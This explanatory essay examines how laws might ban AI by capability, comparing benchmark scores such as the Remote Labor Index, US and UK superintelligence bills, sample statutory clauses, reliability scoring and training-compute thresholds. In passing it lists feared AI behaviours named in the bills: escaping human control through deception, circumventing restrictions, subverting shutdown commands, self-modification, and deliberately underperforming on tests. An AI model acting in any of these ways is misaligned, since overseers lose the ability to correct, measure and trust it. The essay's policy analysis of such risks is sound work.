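# Banning an AI capability by how well it performs: definitions, thresholds, tests and responsibility

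## What it means to ban a technology by how well it performs

A capability ban is a law that forbids people to make or use a machine because of what the machine can do. Several bills on artificial intelligence (AI) take this form. They would prohibit "superintelligence", roughly AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, no matter how its developers produced it. Such a ban is much harder to draft than to propose, and the people who wrote rules for cars, drugs and electric motors faced many of the same difficulties earlier.

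Legislators can define a restricted technology by its design, ingredients or production process, which gives a method-defined class. Or they can define it by what it does and how well, which gives a performance-defined class.

A list of banned drugs is method-defined. It names molecules, so a chemist can check a compound against it before making any, and a prosecutor needs little more than a laboratory report. But a slightly altered molecule is not on the list until somebody adds it, however similar its effects. One remedy is to list what is allowed instead. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes an American example in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, regulators keep a list of chemicals that companies have already made in the United States, and a manufacturer needs a licence to make anything else.

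A speed limit is performance-defined. A driver doing 70 in a 50 zone breaks it whether the vehicle is a diesel van or an electric car, so nobody had to rewrite speed limits when electric cars arrived. But a speed limit restricts only what a driver does at a given moment, so a parked car that could reach 200 doesn't break it.

Electric motors make a closer comparison. The US Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which it defined in 2010 as motors with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The definition depends on what a motor can deliver, whether or not anyone has switched it on. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower is too powerful to be small, and lost in 2011. The two sides disagreed about where "small" stops, not about how to measure horsepower. A ban on an AI capability would likewise apply to a system for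 what it could do, even if nobody had yet put it to that use.

### Why drafters turn to performance

The simplest reason to ban a technology by how well it performs is that the feared harm comes from what it can do. Someone who worries that AI will displace most office workers or escape human control has no particular interest in which training technique made that possible.

The other reason is that methods change. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use training compute as a proxy for what legislators care about. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a system. It is the easiest thing to count about an AI system, developers can estimate it before training starts, and more of it tends to produce a more capable system. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a limit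 written in FLOP covers less and less of what its drafters intended. Compute is also a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and definitions that rely on a chain of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. A rule about performance removes compute from that chain.

What it puts in place of that layer is a measurement problem, and a large one.

### Measuring what an AI system can do

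An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data until the model can turn a request into a useful answer. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks use exam-style questions, but the Remote Labor Index uses jobs, most of which somebody once paid a freelancer to do.

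The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and bought samples of past work from experienced professionals. They added some projects from elsewhere, removed the unsuitable ones and ended with 240, in 23 categories that include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files a worker needs, and the finished piece that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. One client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model with photorealistic images. Another supplies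 a voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because nearly every deliverable in that first round failed, many for obvious reasons such as corrupt files or missing parts. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

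The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The record then rose to 4.17%, or ten projects. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3%, about 99 projects, for the model the company released in November 2026. In early December that was still the best published score. The same table lists 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

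These percentages depend partly on the models and partly on choices that testers and developers made around them.

One choice is the scaffold, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, retry loops) that lets it do more than it could alone. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, in two scaffolds. It passed four projects (1.7%) with a scaffold that let it type commands and two (0.8%) with one that let it operate a graphical desktop, though these counts are too small to make much of the ratio.

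Another is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance. For its 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor where the job needed one, and a spending cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. With fewer resources, the same models would probably have scored lower.

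Testers can also have models work together. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or several copies of one, into a single result. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents produced better results when each was paired with a critic, a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, AI agents that each do part of a task.

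Developers can limit which of a model's capabilities users can reach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which is on general sale, has safeguards that send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Such safeguards complicate testing. The teaching company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that independent testers of the earlier Fable 5 found some of their prompts refused or diverted to a less capable model, so a score for Fable 5 could include another model's answers.

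### Why ability is hard to write into law

Ability rises by degrees. The best system passed six projects, then ten, then 38, then about 99, and no step in that series marks a change from one kind of system to another. Ability also rises unevenly. One common way of summarising capability, the time horizon, is based on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested that assumption against the index and found that models did not fail more often on the longer projects. They finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A system that passes half the index is therefore a full replacement for a professional on some jobs and no use on others, and two systems with the same score may differ in which jobs those are.

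A model's measured ability also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, graded models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. On the Remote Labor Index, they scored 17.9% and 20.8%. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Epoch's figure is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, with credit for partial success, whereas the index counts only whole projects that a client would accept. If the legal limit were 50%, both models would be over it on Epoch's test but well under it on the index. A regulator could also reach either conclusion from Epoch's own data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of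 the six newer models tested on Epoch's work tasks met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

Changing the judge changes the score as well. Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, scoring GPT-5.5 at 17.9% where people scored it at 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% where people scored it at 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which helps researchers but is of very little use to a court that has to apply a fixed number. One GPT-5.5 deliverable shows how a judge could be misled. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

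Even a well-judged benchmark covers only its own tasks. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, so a system could score 100% and still do worse than people at tutoring or project management. Hong and colleagues also point out that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark, and the score then overstates what the models can do elsewhere.

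The last difficulty is that AI developers can generally measure what a model can do only after training it, whereas a driver has a speedometer and a chemist knows the formula before starting. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that definitions based on capability are a poor tool for regulating development, though they can still work between training and release. Under a ban on building, a developer could learn that a model was illegal only after training it. Developers can try to predict a new model's ability from the last one, but scores can jump in a single release. The score on the index rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which is much closer to one half.

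### A sample clause

A short ban makes these problems easier to handle one at a time. The following clause is invented:

> No person may build or run an AI system that completes half or more of a fixed set of paid remote-work projects to a professional's standard.

If the fixed set were the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, the line would fall at 120. Fable 5.2, at about 99, would be lawful with some 21 projects to spare. That much is arithmetic. A drafter would still have to settle the following:

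1. **Wording.** "Completes" might or might not allow a person to help along the way. "A professional's standard" could mean the work of the freelancer who originally did the job, or of an average one, or of a good one.
2. **The quantity measured.** The drafter can count completed projects, as the clause does, or restrict something easier to check, such as training compute. American export controls, which have set performance limits on computers and chips for decades, are the main body of experience with such limits.
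3. **The threshold.** The clause needs a reason for choosing one half over 40% or 60%, and some treatment of a system that lands at 119.
4. **The test.** Somebody has to choose the scaffold, the time allowed and the budget. Anthropic now advertises a high score on the index. Under the clause, it would gain from a low one.
5. **The system judged and the person responsible.** The candidates for judgment include the bare model, the product with its safeguards on, and a thousand copies working together. The person who answers for the result could be the developer, the company that runs the system, or a customer who wrapped a lawful model in a better scaffold.
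6. **Proof.** A court needs evidence that the system reached 120 projects, from evaluators who sometimes disagree and with projects that must stay secret to be of any use.
7. **Change.** Freelance work will alter, private projects will leak, and one half may come to look too strict or too lax. Some person or body needs the power to revise the set and the number, and limits on that power.

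## Writing the definition: the wordings proposed so far

The sample clause bans a system based on how its work compares with a professional's. Legislators have tried that approach and two others. Some name a disaster the system could cause, such as the overthrow of a government, and others list dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. Most proposals mix these approaches, and small differences in wording determine whether today's AI is legal.

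### Four texts

The oldest wording is in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of any "dual-use foundation model" to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The term covered large general-purpose models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful automated hacking, and escaping human control through deception. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

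Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would not ban superintelligence, but it defines it as a system that works on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and can change itself in ways that might escape human control.

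The British text is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from the campaign group ControlAI. A bill of the same name reached Parliament on 8 September 2026. The quotations here come from the draft ControlAI had published by May, and the parliamentary version may differ in places.

The best-known wording is in the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary and introduced the full bill on 23 September. ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Still, most of the argument has been about this text. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".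 Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six.

| Text | Wording | Approach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" | Dangerous skills | Developer reports to government |
| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works alone, can change itself | Mainly comparison with people | Government tests |
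| S. 5493, summary by Sanders and Casar | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | Comparison with people | Ban |
| S. 5493, same summary | "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Named disaster | Ban |
| S. 5493 as introduced | Any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Dangerous skills | Ban |
| UK draft, section 3 | "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" | Named disaster | Ban |
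| UK draft, section 5 | Four "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulation | Dangerous skills | Precautions, and a ban on deliberately improving them |

### Comparison with people

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. Their press statement from the same day, which Gizmodo quoted in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The introduced bill seems to have followed the press statement. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department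 of AI*, describes one that beats people in most domains or tasks. Both are reporters' paraphrases, so a legal argument should not rest on their exact wording. Still, the differences between "match" and "exceed", and between "a broad range" and "most", are large enough to change whether a real system counts as superintelligent.

A ban on AI that can "match or exceed" people would prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means a system beyond AGI, which would equal human reasoning, as Roll Call explained in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the Sanders announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could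 use Brockman's remark as evidence under "match or exceed", but not under "exceeds" alone.

Changing "a broad range" to "most" has a similar effect on Fable 5.2, which completed about 99 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. A judge could easily call 99 professional jobs a broad range of tasks, but they are fewer than half of the set. So on this one benchmark, the model is arguably banned under the summary's wording and clearly lawful under the wording Stan describes.

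The phrase "domains or tasks" makes things worse, because the two counts can give different results. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories of work. If twelve of those categories held six projects each, and a system passed four of the six in all twelve and nothing anywhere else, it would have succeeded at most of the projects in a majority of domains. It would also have passed only 48 projects, or 20% of the tasks. If a statute allows either count, whoever brings the case can choose which one to use.

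None of the proposals specifies which people an AI should be compared with, so "human cognitive performance" could refer to a random adult, a freelancer or an employee. An adult picked at random would probably fail nearly all 240 projects, since few people can both animate an advertisement and model a ring in 3D, and every leading model of late 2026 already does better over the set as a whole. Fable 5.2 does at least as well as the freelancers who delivered the original work on about two projects in five. None of the six newer models that Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee.

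Freelancers now use AI themselves, so "human performance" could mean their work with or without it. If AI-assisted work counts, the threshold rises with every new model, and a ban might never apply to anything. The safest definition would fix a group of people and a date for the comparison.

S. 2938 is narrower because it appears to require all three of its traits. A system that matched people at most tasks but could not alter itself would fall outside the definition. The self-alteration condition reduces the risk of banning an ordinary office assistant, but it also leaves a gap, because a system could do most of the world's office work, and cause all the economic damage people fear from that, without changing its own code.

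Three evaluators can judge whether an AI's animation is as good as a freelancer's, but nobody can judge whether a system beats people at most tasks, because there is no agreed list of tasks. Any test has to use a sample of tasks, and unless the law specifies the sample, each side in a trial will choose its own.

### Ability to cause a named disaster

Section 3 of the UK draft drops the comparison. It covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The American bill has a similar provision. In the September summary, it covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The Associated Press account of the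 introduced version adds the destruction of humanity.

This wording has an advantage over those based on comparison. Someone who fears loss of control doesn't care whether an AI can transcribe music, and under section 3 it makes no difference. A system could outperform every accountant in Britain and remain lawful, provided it posed no threat to the state. Drafters also don't have to choose a standard of comparison or count tasks.

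However, the wording might also cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which describes almost anything that uses machine learning. A swarm of attack drones steered by such software could neutralise a police force, and probably an army unit, so it might fit section 3. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so the armed forces could not assume that their own drones were exempt.

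Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act alone. ControlAI wrote a careful test for independence, under which a person's involvement must be nominal, limited to supplying resources and access, or otherwise too slight to count as meaningful control. But that test applies to the precursor skills in section 5. Section 3 uses only the words "can cause", which could cover a hacking tool used by a hostile government. The American summary is stricter on this point, because a system must be able both to plan the disempowerment and to execute it, though it also uses the broad term "undermining", which some people would apply to a good propaganda generator.

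Judging whether a late-2026 model meets either definition is very hard, because testers can't let it try to overthrow a government. They can test whether it breaks into a mock network or persuades volunteers to hand over passwords, and then infer what it might do against real targets. Two competent evaluators could watch the same exercises and disagree completely about that inference.

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez raised this kind of difficulty a year before either bill existed. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernandez, 2025) responds to proposals that defined AGI as, roughly, whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argues that a ban has to work before the harm occurs. If only the final catastrophe distinguishes banned systems from others, nobody can establish that a system was banned until the catastrophe has happened, and by then no court will be left to hear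 the case. She therefore argues that legislators should ban the abilities that make the catastrophe possible. She notes that other laws already work this way. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody breaks in, and an American exporter who ships restricted software without a licence breaks the law regardless of intent.

Read literally, her argument does not defeat the two bills, because both cover systems that *can* cause the disaster or have the capability to. A regulator therefore need not wait for it to happen. The law treats bombs in much the same way. Her objection is still serious as a point about evidence. Experts know what a bomb can do because people have set off others like it, but there is no comparable record for an AI that disables a state.

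Hernandez also answers a question from TsviBT, a writer on AI risk, who asks why fuzzy definitions wouldn't work here when the legal system uses them all the time. She replies that society can absorb a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, whereas one mistake about AGI could be its last. She also expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, with fines instead of prison. Companies would then treat a vague line as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while getting most of what the law was meant to stop. This argument is somewhat dated, since both the British draft and the American bill provide for prison. Her argument about the danger of a single mistake still applies, but it can also support a vague definition. If a missed case is catastrophic, a drafter may prefer a vague ban that is too wide to a precise one with a gap in it.

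Her model for a better definition is nuclear law, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Those figures mostly trigger inspections and export rules rather than outright bans, but she is right that they let officials act early and without argument. They work because they are set in physical units that can be measured. For AI she suggests, purely as illustrations, autonomous replication, gathering resources at scale and systematic deception. None of these has a comparable unit, and finding one is most of the work of writing the definition.

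### A list of dangerous skills

Drafters who follow her advice will write a list, and three of the four texts have one. All three lists include weapons, hacking and deception in some form, but their other items differ.

The UK draft adds the ability to obtain financial resources. It leaves ministers to specify the skills in regulations, but they must include this one and three others: gaining unauthorised access to computer systems independently ("cybersecurity attack capability"), manipulating people into harmful acts, and developing high-risk technology. Press accounts of the American bill name five of its six precursor characteristics. Reason gives two: the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds three: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans,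 and modifying its own functions.

Lists of specific capabilities avoid much of the trouble with the other two approaches. Testers mostly don't need to decide which people to compare a system with, because they can check directly whether it can, for example, break into a computer. "Uplift" is an exception, since testers have to compare people who have the AI with people who do not. Lists also give specialists something definite to test, and a security team can already try a model on a test network.

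A list of capabilities does not specify how well a system must perform. Breaking into a badly protected website and breaking into a central bank are both unauthorised access, and any of the leading models of late 2026 can probably do the first. The British definition of financial capability has the same problem. It covers a system that can independently obtain "revenue-generating activity" sufficient to acquire services or infrastructure, and a system still counts as independent if a person only provides access. An AI agent that takes freelance jobs through an account its owner opened, and earns enough to rent a server, seems to qualify. If so, the Remote Labor Index is close to a test of a forbidden skill. The definition of high-risk technology likewise includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which covers every car.

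The legal consequences of meeting a definition therefore matter as much as the definition itself. The UK draft would require developers to take precautions against a "material improvement" in a precursor skill and make it an offence to deliberately set out to produce one, but it would not outlaw a system just for having the skill. These rules would still cause problems for some people with no interest in superintelligence. Security firms train AI to break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before attackers do. An AI that can do this can generally do it without permission too, and the draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence.

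The American bill goes further, and this is the largest difference between the September summary and the text that followed. In the summary, the new federal agency monitors and removes dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The introduced bill, according to Reason, bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the six characteristics. Stan reports a milder account from the sponsors' own section-by-section summary, which treats self-modification only as a warning sign. If Reason describes the text correctly, one such sign is enough to make a system illegal.

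### Whether the American bill already bans today's AI

Schlangen's main complaint in Reason is that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built, if its sponsors are right about what AI can do. In their press release for the bill, the sponsors said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities match characteristics listed in the bill's definition, and a model needs only one to meet it.

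He also cites a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI use accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI use raised the pace by over 50%. Lawyers could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research. As Schlangen says, "automate" needs no adverb, and the bill requires only that AI automate research or greatly accelerate it, not both.

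A court would want proof about a particular model, and a press release would not provide it. A defendant could also argue that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it without people, which would be a much higher bar. The objection is still strong, and it is stronger for the traits that Schlangen does not dwell on. Any language model that can bluff at poker can deceive a human. An agent with permission to edit its own instructions and tools can, on an ordinary reading, modify its own functions. Unless the bill narrows these phrases considerably, a small business assistant could have two precursor characteristics.

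Part of this may be intentional. The bill separately pauses development of advanced systems until a new department has rules in place. Stan puts the threshold at 10^25 or more training operations. Casar has also called for a short separate bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, because he thinks it is too dangerous to leave unchecked now. But he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. The pause is temporary and aimed at large systems, whereas the precursor ban has no time or size limit and also covers possession. If it covers current models, companies would break the law by storing them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worries, credited them with taking the subject seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

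Schlangen also objects to banning systems for what they could do when they have not yet done any harm. That criticism applies to every capability ban, and Hernandez has already answered it by pointing out that a rule that waits for the harm is useless when the harm is extinction. Schlangen's narrower point about overbreadth is harder to answer. The drafters followed Hernandez's advice to ban precursors but did not say how much of each would trigger the ban, which made the definition too broad.

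One reply is to start with a broad ban and narrow it later. Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the reasoning that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. On this view, Congress can fix a ban that covers harmless systems by adding exemptions, but a ban that misses a dangerous system could not be fixed in time. That is a sensible way to compare the two mistakes, but it assumes that Congress will add the exemptions quickly. Until then, people who make ordinary software would depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them, and every useful product would need its own exemption. Such a ban would work as a licensing system, and if that is the intention, it would be better to draft one.

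The other reply is to put the aim in the statute and leave the detail to regulations. Yampolskiy also supports this approach, since the petition cites him for the point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. ControlAI's draft takes this approach to precursor skills. Parliament would name the skills, and the minister would then prescribe precautions and could add evaluation methods and thresholds, which a court would treat as evidence but not as conclusive. Before making the rules, the minister would have to show Parliament which threats they address, how each precaution helps, and why the rules go no further than the threats require. That last requirement directly addresses overbreadth, and the American bill would be better with something like it.

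Section 3 does not let the minister specify when a system "can cause serious damage", so the most important offence depends on the least defined phrase in the draft. A law that leaves the detail for later will rely on its stopgap for a while, possibly permanently, and drafters should choose the stopgap with that in mind. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting and applied a stopgap threshold of 10^26 training operations in the meantime. The department proposed a rule in 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The easily counted stopgap, rather than the order's careful definition covering weapons and hacking, therefore determined who had to report.

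### The sample clause in three versions

The original clause already compares AI with people. Tightened to deal with the problems above, it might read:

> No person may build or run an AI system that, once given the brief and files, completes 120 or more of the 240 projects in the official set without human help, each at least as well as the professional's work kept with the set.

This wording sets the number of tasks at 120 and measures the system against particular freelancers whose work is on file, so evaluators can compare one finished piece with another. Fable 5.2 is lawful under it, at about 99 tasks. The clause covers any system that could take over half of this work, whatever its design. It misses a system that is bad at animation but very good at breaking into banks, and it ignores tutoring, management and everything else outside the set. It would also ban a system that could only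 draw, design and edit, if it did so very well on 120 tasks.

A version that names a disaster has to start from the harm that such a clause is presumably about, which is people losing their livelihoods:

> No person may build or run an AI system that can put half or more of the country's remote workers out of paid work.

A definition based on the share of jobs a system would replace covers some cases that the benchmark version misses. A cheap system that scores 35% might still replace a great many people if employers decided it was good enough, and a developer could not avoid the ban by training a model to fail the official projects. But whether a system meets this definition depends on wages, prices and the choices of thousands of employers as much as on the system, so the developer cannot know in advance. Economists might agree on it only years afterwards, if at all. Nobody could say whether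 Fable 5.2 meets it, because we can infer little about the share of jobs that would go from a 41.3% pass rate on projects. Hernandez's objection applies here almost unchanged.

The list version, with items adapted from the real bills, might be:

> No person may build or run an AI system that can, without meaningful human direction, do any of the following: find and complete paid work and spend the earnings on computing power for itself; gain unauthorised access to a client's computers; or deceive a client about who did the work.

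Testers could check each item separately, and a system that did excellent animation under its owner's supervision would be allowed. A system with none of the listed skills would be allowed even if it passed all 240 projects, so this version does nothing about lost jobs. It misses any danger that the drafter failed to think of. It also bans too much, because any model that can write a covering letter can write a dishonest one. The drafter could reduce this problem by removing deception from the list, or by limiting the hacking item to computers that meet a stated security standard. The hacking item would then depend on how strong the standard is and how often the system has to succeed, so the list needs numbers as well.

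## Choosing what to measure: the capability itself or a proxy such as computing power

Both the original sample clause and its list version need more numbers. With a threshold of "half of the projects", two competent testers could run the same model on the same 240 projects and report scores on either side of 120 without either making a mistake. Their scores could differ because they assumed different limits on how many attempts the model gets and how much it may spend. A drafter can write those limits into the law or instead regulate something easier to count, such as the computing power used in training.

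### The parts of a performance measure

A complete measure states which tasks the system attempts, which people it has to match, how often it must succeed, how much time and money it may use, and whether it is judged on its best attempt or on what it does reliably. If the law leaves one of these out, whoever runs the test chooses it.

Counting only reliable results can change a score more than switching to a new model does. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model had six attempts at each question.

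A model's score on a question can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of six attempts. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. If four of the six attempts are picked at random, at least one is certain to be right, so its best-of-four score is 100%. If the rule requires all four to be right, its score is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the mistake.

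The study's strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on all four tries. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 got 93.4% on a single try and 73.7% on the strict score. That gap of nearly 20 points is much larger than its gain of about 8 points over Fable 5.1 in single-try accuracy.

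The choice of how to count repeated attempts could decide a case under the sample clause. Suppose a system always passes 56 of the 240 projects, never passes another 56, and passes each of the other 128 on half of its attempts. With one attempt at each project, it would average 120 passes, exactly the legal limit. With four attempts at each, the expected total is 176 if one success is enough for a project to count, and 64 if all four attempts must succeed.

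How to count success depends on the harm. For a ban on hacking, the best attempt matters, because an attacker only needs to succeed once. For a ban aimed at the loss of office jobs, reliability matters more. METR (2026) pointed out in January that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It was warning against a common misreading of its headline measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made time horizons about five times shorter.

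Testers should require the same repeated success from people as from the machine. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each family with pen and paper, and kept only the families whose question at least three of them got right. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of individual answers were correct, but all four people were right on only 86 (63%). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right in all four attempts on 97.5% of all the questions, though this is a rough comparison because four people answering once each are not the same as one person answering four times. A law that required a machine to be right every time but a person to be right only once would make the machine look weaker than it is.

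The mix of tasks also affects how models compare with people. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks. Adding logic questions would put the same models further ahead. Kelly and colleagues also included only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but in a legal test it would favour the developer by lowering the models' scores. The comparison also depends on how human results are averaged. METR found that its human completion times vary so much that using an ordinary average instead of a geometric one would raise them by about 25%.

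Drafters probably forget money most easily. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent, given the same money, improve something by the same amount. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. It then ran agents on the same problem and, after more than $10,000 of spending, estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, vanished on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains and had horizons in the thousands of dollars, doing better than a person would have on a budget of $1,000 but worse on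 $10,000.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a general pattern in which an agent can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so extra money soon stops helping. While that holds, the exact budget in a statute matters little once it is generous. METR expects the pattern to end at some point, after which agents would be ahead of people at every budget and the horizon would no longer exist. A ban on fully automated AI research could use that point as its threshold without having to pick a budget, but agents would have to reach it on many problems, not just one.

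With all five parts filled in, the sample clause becomes longer:

> No person may build or run an AI system that completes at least 120 of the 240 projects in the official set, each at least as well as the professional's work kept with the set. For this test, the system has the brief and files, no human help, one attempt at each project, 24 hours, and a budget equal to what the professional charged.

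The budget is capped at the freelancer's fee because a client has a reason to switch to AI when it costs no more than the freelancer. As a result, a system that passes 130 projects at twice the freelancers' prices is lawful, but becomes unlawful if cheaper computing brings its cost down to theirs, even though the system itself hasn't changed. That is reasonable for a ban meant to protect jobs. It would be a mistake in a ban on hacking, since a hostile government would not limit its spending to a freelancer's fee.

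### Training compute as a proxy

Legislators can avoid nearly all of this by counting computation. The total is roughly the number of chips times their actual speed times the length of the training run. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of the mid-2020s, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 of them would do 10^25 operations in 90 days. A developer has to plan those numbers before training starts, and an inspector can check them against chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. A developer also cannot lower the total by having the model do badly on tests on purpose.

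A fixed limit on training computation allows more capable models as training methods improve, at a rate that can be estimated. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, a level that took 10^25 operations at the start takes 10^25 divided by 3^t after t years.

| Years after the law | Operations needed to match a 10^25 model from year 0 | A new 10^25 model is as able as a year-0 model trained on |
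|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^27 |

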